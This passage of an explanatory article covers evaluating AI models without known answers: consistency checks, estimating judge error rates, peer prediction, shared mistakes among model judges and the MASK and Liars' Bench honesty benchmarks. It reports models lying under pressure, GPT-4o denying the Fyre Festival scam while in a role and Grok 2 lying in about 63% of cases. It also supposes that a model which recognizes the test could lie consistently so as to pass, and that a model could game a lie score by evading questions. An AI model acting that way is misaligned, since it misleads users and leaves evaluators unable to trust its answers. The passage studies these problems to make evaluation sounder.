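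The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, according to an estimate by a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong. In the same discussion, an author accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgments.

Two of the models' faults can be seen without relying on the experts' taste. Reversing the order of the proposals moved some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals came from different prompts. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

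### Contradictions as evidence

Reversing the order of two proposals is a simple consistency check. A judge that picks whichever comes first must be wrong in one of the two orders, though the check doesn't reveal which proposal is better. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using such checks to evaluate models that may know more than any person. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen, though a record can't get worse. A model deciding bail cases granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

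For forecasts, a contradiction also shows a minimum size of error. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the Tarn footbridge will reopen this year and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it will stay shut. The two should add up to 100%, but they exceed it by *d* = 0.2. Taking half of the excess from each gives 60% and 40%. Whatever happens to the bridge, the corrected forecasts have a lower total squared error, and the difference is always

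$$\frac{d^2}{2} = 0.02$$

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence that a model is right than failing one is that it's wrong. A model that wrongly believes a storm closed the bridge can answer every related question consistently and be wrong each time. Training a model to be consistent could make such mistakes harder to find, by removing the contradictions without correcting the belief.

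### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two rates into its estimates, the share *T* of right answers that the judge accepts and the share *F* of wrong answers that it accepts. In the simplest case, if the judge accepts a share *A* of a model's answers, the model's accuracy is

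$$a = \frac{A-F}{T-F}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and accepts 76% of a model's answers. The model's accuracy is then (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. But if the judge is more likely to accept this model's mistakes, and actually accepts 40% of them, the model's accuracy is only 72%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* partly allows for this by letting the rates vary between groups of answers.

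The two rates usually come from answers that people have already graded, but statisticians in medicine found ways to estimate them without an answer key. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a method for cases where several clinicians assess the same patients. It starts with a rough guess at each patient's true condition, such as the majority view, and uses those guesses to estimate how often each clinician errs. It then revises the guesses by giving more weight to reliable clinicians, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

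Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect diagnostic tests can be enough to estimate the tests' error rates and the rates of disease, if doctors use both tests on two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are the disease rate in each population and two error rates for each test. The four possible combinations of results give three independent figures for each population, or six in total, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

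Three judges who grade the same answers can serve as a simple example. Assume that each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, that all do better than chance, and that they err independently. If *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the accuracies of the first two judges and *g*<sub>12</sub> is how often their verdicts agree, then

$$2g_{12}-1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they give the first judge's accuracy:

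$$2a_1-1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}$$

If the first judge agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66%, and the second and third agree with each other 62% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for the first judge, without requiring any known correct answers.

Now suppose all three judges make the same mistake on a fifth of the answers and behave as before on the rest. The table compares their true accuracy with the estimate.

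| Judge | Accuracy with independent errors | Estimate | Accuracy with shared mistakes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 56% | 78% |

The shared mistakes lowered every judge's accuracy but raised every estimate of it, because the formula counts all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy. More elaborate models can allow for some dependence between judges' errors, but only with more information or an assumption about which judges err together.

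### Rewarding agreement

Economists developed peer prediction, a family of methods for getting honest reports when nobody can check them. The simplest method pays people when their answers match, but it fails because they can all give the same answer without thinking. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a version that subtracts the matches that would occur anyway. Two respondents earn a point if they agree on the same question and lose one if their answers to two different questions match.

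Suppose two models judge a set of statements. Half the statements are true and half are long, and length is unrelated to truth. Each model's own answer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| What both models do | Agree on the same statement | Agree on different statements | Average payoff |
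|---|---|---|---|
| Report their own answers | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always answer "true" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Answer "true" if the statement is long | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Honest reporting scores higher than a constant answer or random guessing, but much lower than a rule unrelated to truth if both models follow that rule. Training on similar text could lead both models to follow the same rule without coordinating.

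A popular misconception has the same effect on a single question. If the other model has a 90% chance of giving the false answer, repeating that answer scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, while the correct answer scores −0.4. Correct disagreement loses points, as it does with a wrong reference, but here the mistake comes from the other model.

### How often models share mistakes

In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured shared errors across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and random errors, they would match a third of the time. Some of the overlap is natural, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

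Judges also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a decision model meant to do the same grading faster and at lower cost. Jev made 92 errors on HealthBench criteria, and 55.8% of the other judges' verdicts in those cases were also wrong. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 27.5%.

This limits what a panel of judges can do. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three share three-quarters of their errors, the vote is right only about 84% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the middle verdict of the three language models never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. That comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to pick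 the best one. An earlier study cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* found that a panel of small judges from different model families could match human ratings more closely than one large judge. Panels are probably worth trying, but a unanimous verdict from judges who share errors is weaker evidence than one from independent judges.

### Comparing a statement with a belief

An evaluator can test honesty without knowing the right answer, because honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without that pressure. In one case, the model acts as an assistant to the public relations team of the Fyre Festival, a fraudulent 2017 music festival, and a user asks whether the festival is scamming its customers. The researchers also ask about the same fact in several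 ways in separate conversations without the role, and a model judge decides whether the statement made under pressure contradicts those answers. GPT-4o denied the scam in its role, although it otherwise described the festival as a fraud.

Only MASK's separate accuracy score depends on a reference. Suppose the reference for the Tarn footbridge is wrong, and a model correctly believes that rusted cables closed the bridge. The model loses a point for accuracy. If it gives the same answer to a town official who wants to hear that the flood was the cause, MASK still counts it as honest.

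None of the models Ren and colleagues tested was honest in even half of the cases, and xAI's Grok 2 lied in about 63% of them. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Telling a model to be honest reduced the lying but did not stop it. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to tempt models into lying. They are better suited to comparing models. In August 2025, xAI made a MASK result one of its conditions for releasing a model, but set a loose limit that allowed any rate of lying below 50%.

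Later work, such as Liars' Bench from November 2025, covers a wider range of lies. Liars' Bench has 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models with public weights. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in whether they are about the world or the model itself. The paper tests three methods of lie detection, including some that read a model's internal activity. The methods regularly missed some kinds of lie, especially when the conversation alone didn't reveal whether the model had lied.

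All of this depends on establishing what the model believes, and a neutral answer is imperfect evidence of that. If training on a wrong key had taught a model to give 48 as the area of the triangle in every setting, MASK would record 48 as its belief and count repeating it under pressure as honest. That would be fair if the model had no other answer, but wrong if it could still work out 24, as Claude Opus 4.6 did before it answered 48. A model that told the same lie in neutral and pressured conversations would also pass because its answers matched, and one that recognized the test might do this deliberately.

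The pressured answer can also be hard to interpret, because a model told to speak for a festival's publicists may treat the conversation as fiction. Its denial would then be closer to acting than to lying, though the user would still be misled. MASK also compares answers rather than degrees of confidence, so a model that is 60% sure but claims to be certain can pass. If the score counts only lies, a model can improve it by evading every awkward question, much as it can lower a hallucination rate by declining to answer.

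### What a correct reference adds

For questions with one right answer, none of these methods grades as accurately as using a good answer key. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, on 500 pairs. The judge scored 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead of that knowledge. Part of the gain from the reference is almost automatic, because a correct answer in that test repeats the reference. This is less of a concern for the BFF-Bench results, because judges there graded explanations rather than copies of the key.

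A reference is less useful when many answers are acceptable. On 310 summaries in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, having a reference led the judge to mark more correct sentences as wrong, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A faulty reference does more harm. The BFF-Bench researchers found that a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none because it led the judge to reject correct responses.

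People don't have to write every reference. In the BFF-Bench experiments, references written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked about as well as references from experts. Checking an answer still takes expertise, but usually less time than writing one.

Evaluators could reduce human grading further by having people grade a small sample and using it to correct a model judge's errors on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that this saves at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The saving is usually smaller. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge wrongly rejects 10 of those answers and wrongly accepts 10 of the other 20. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.375. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting, the judge reduces the number of human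 labels needed by 0.375², or 14%, so people would have to grade about 860 answers instead of 1,000.
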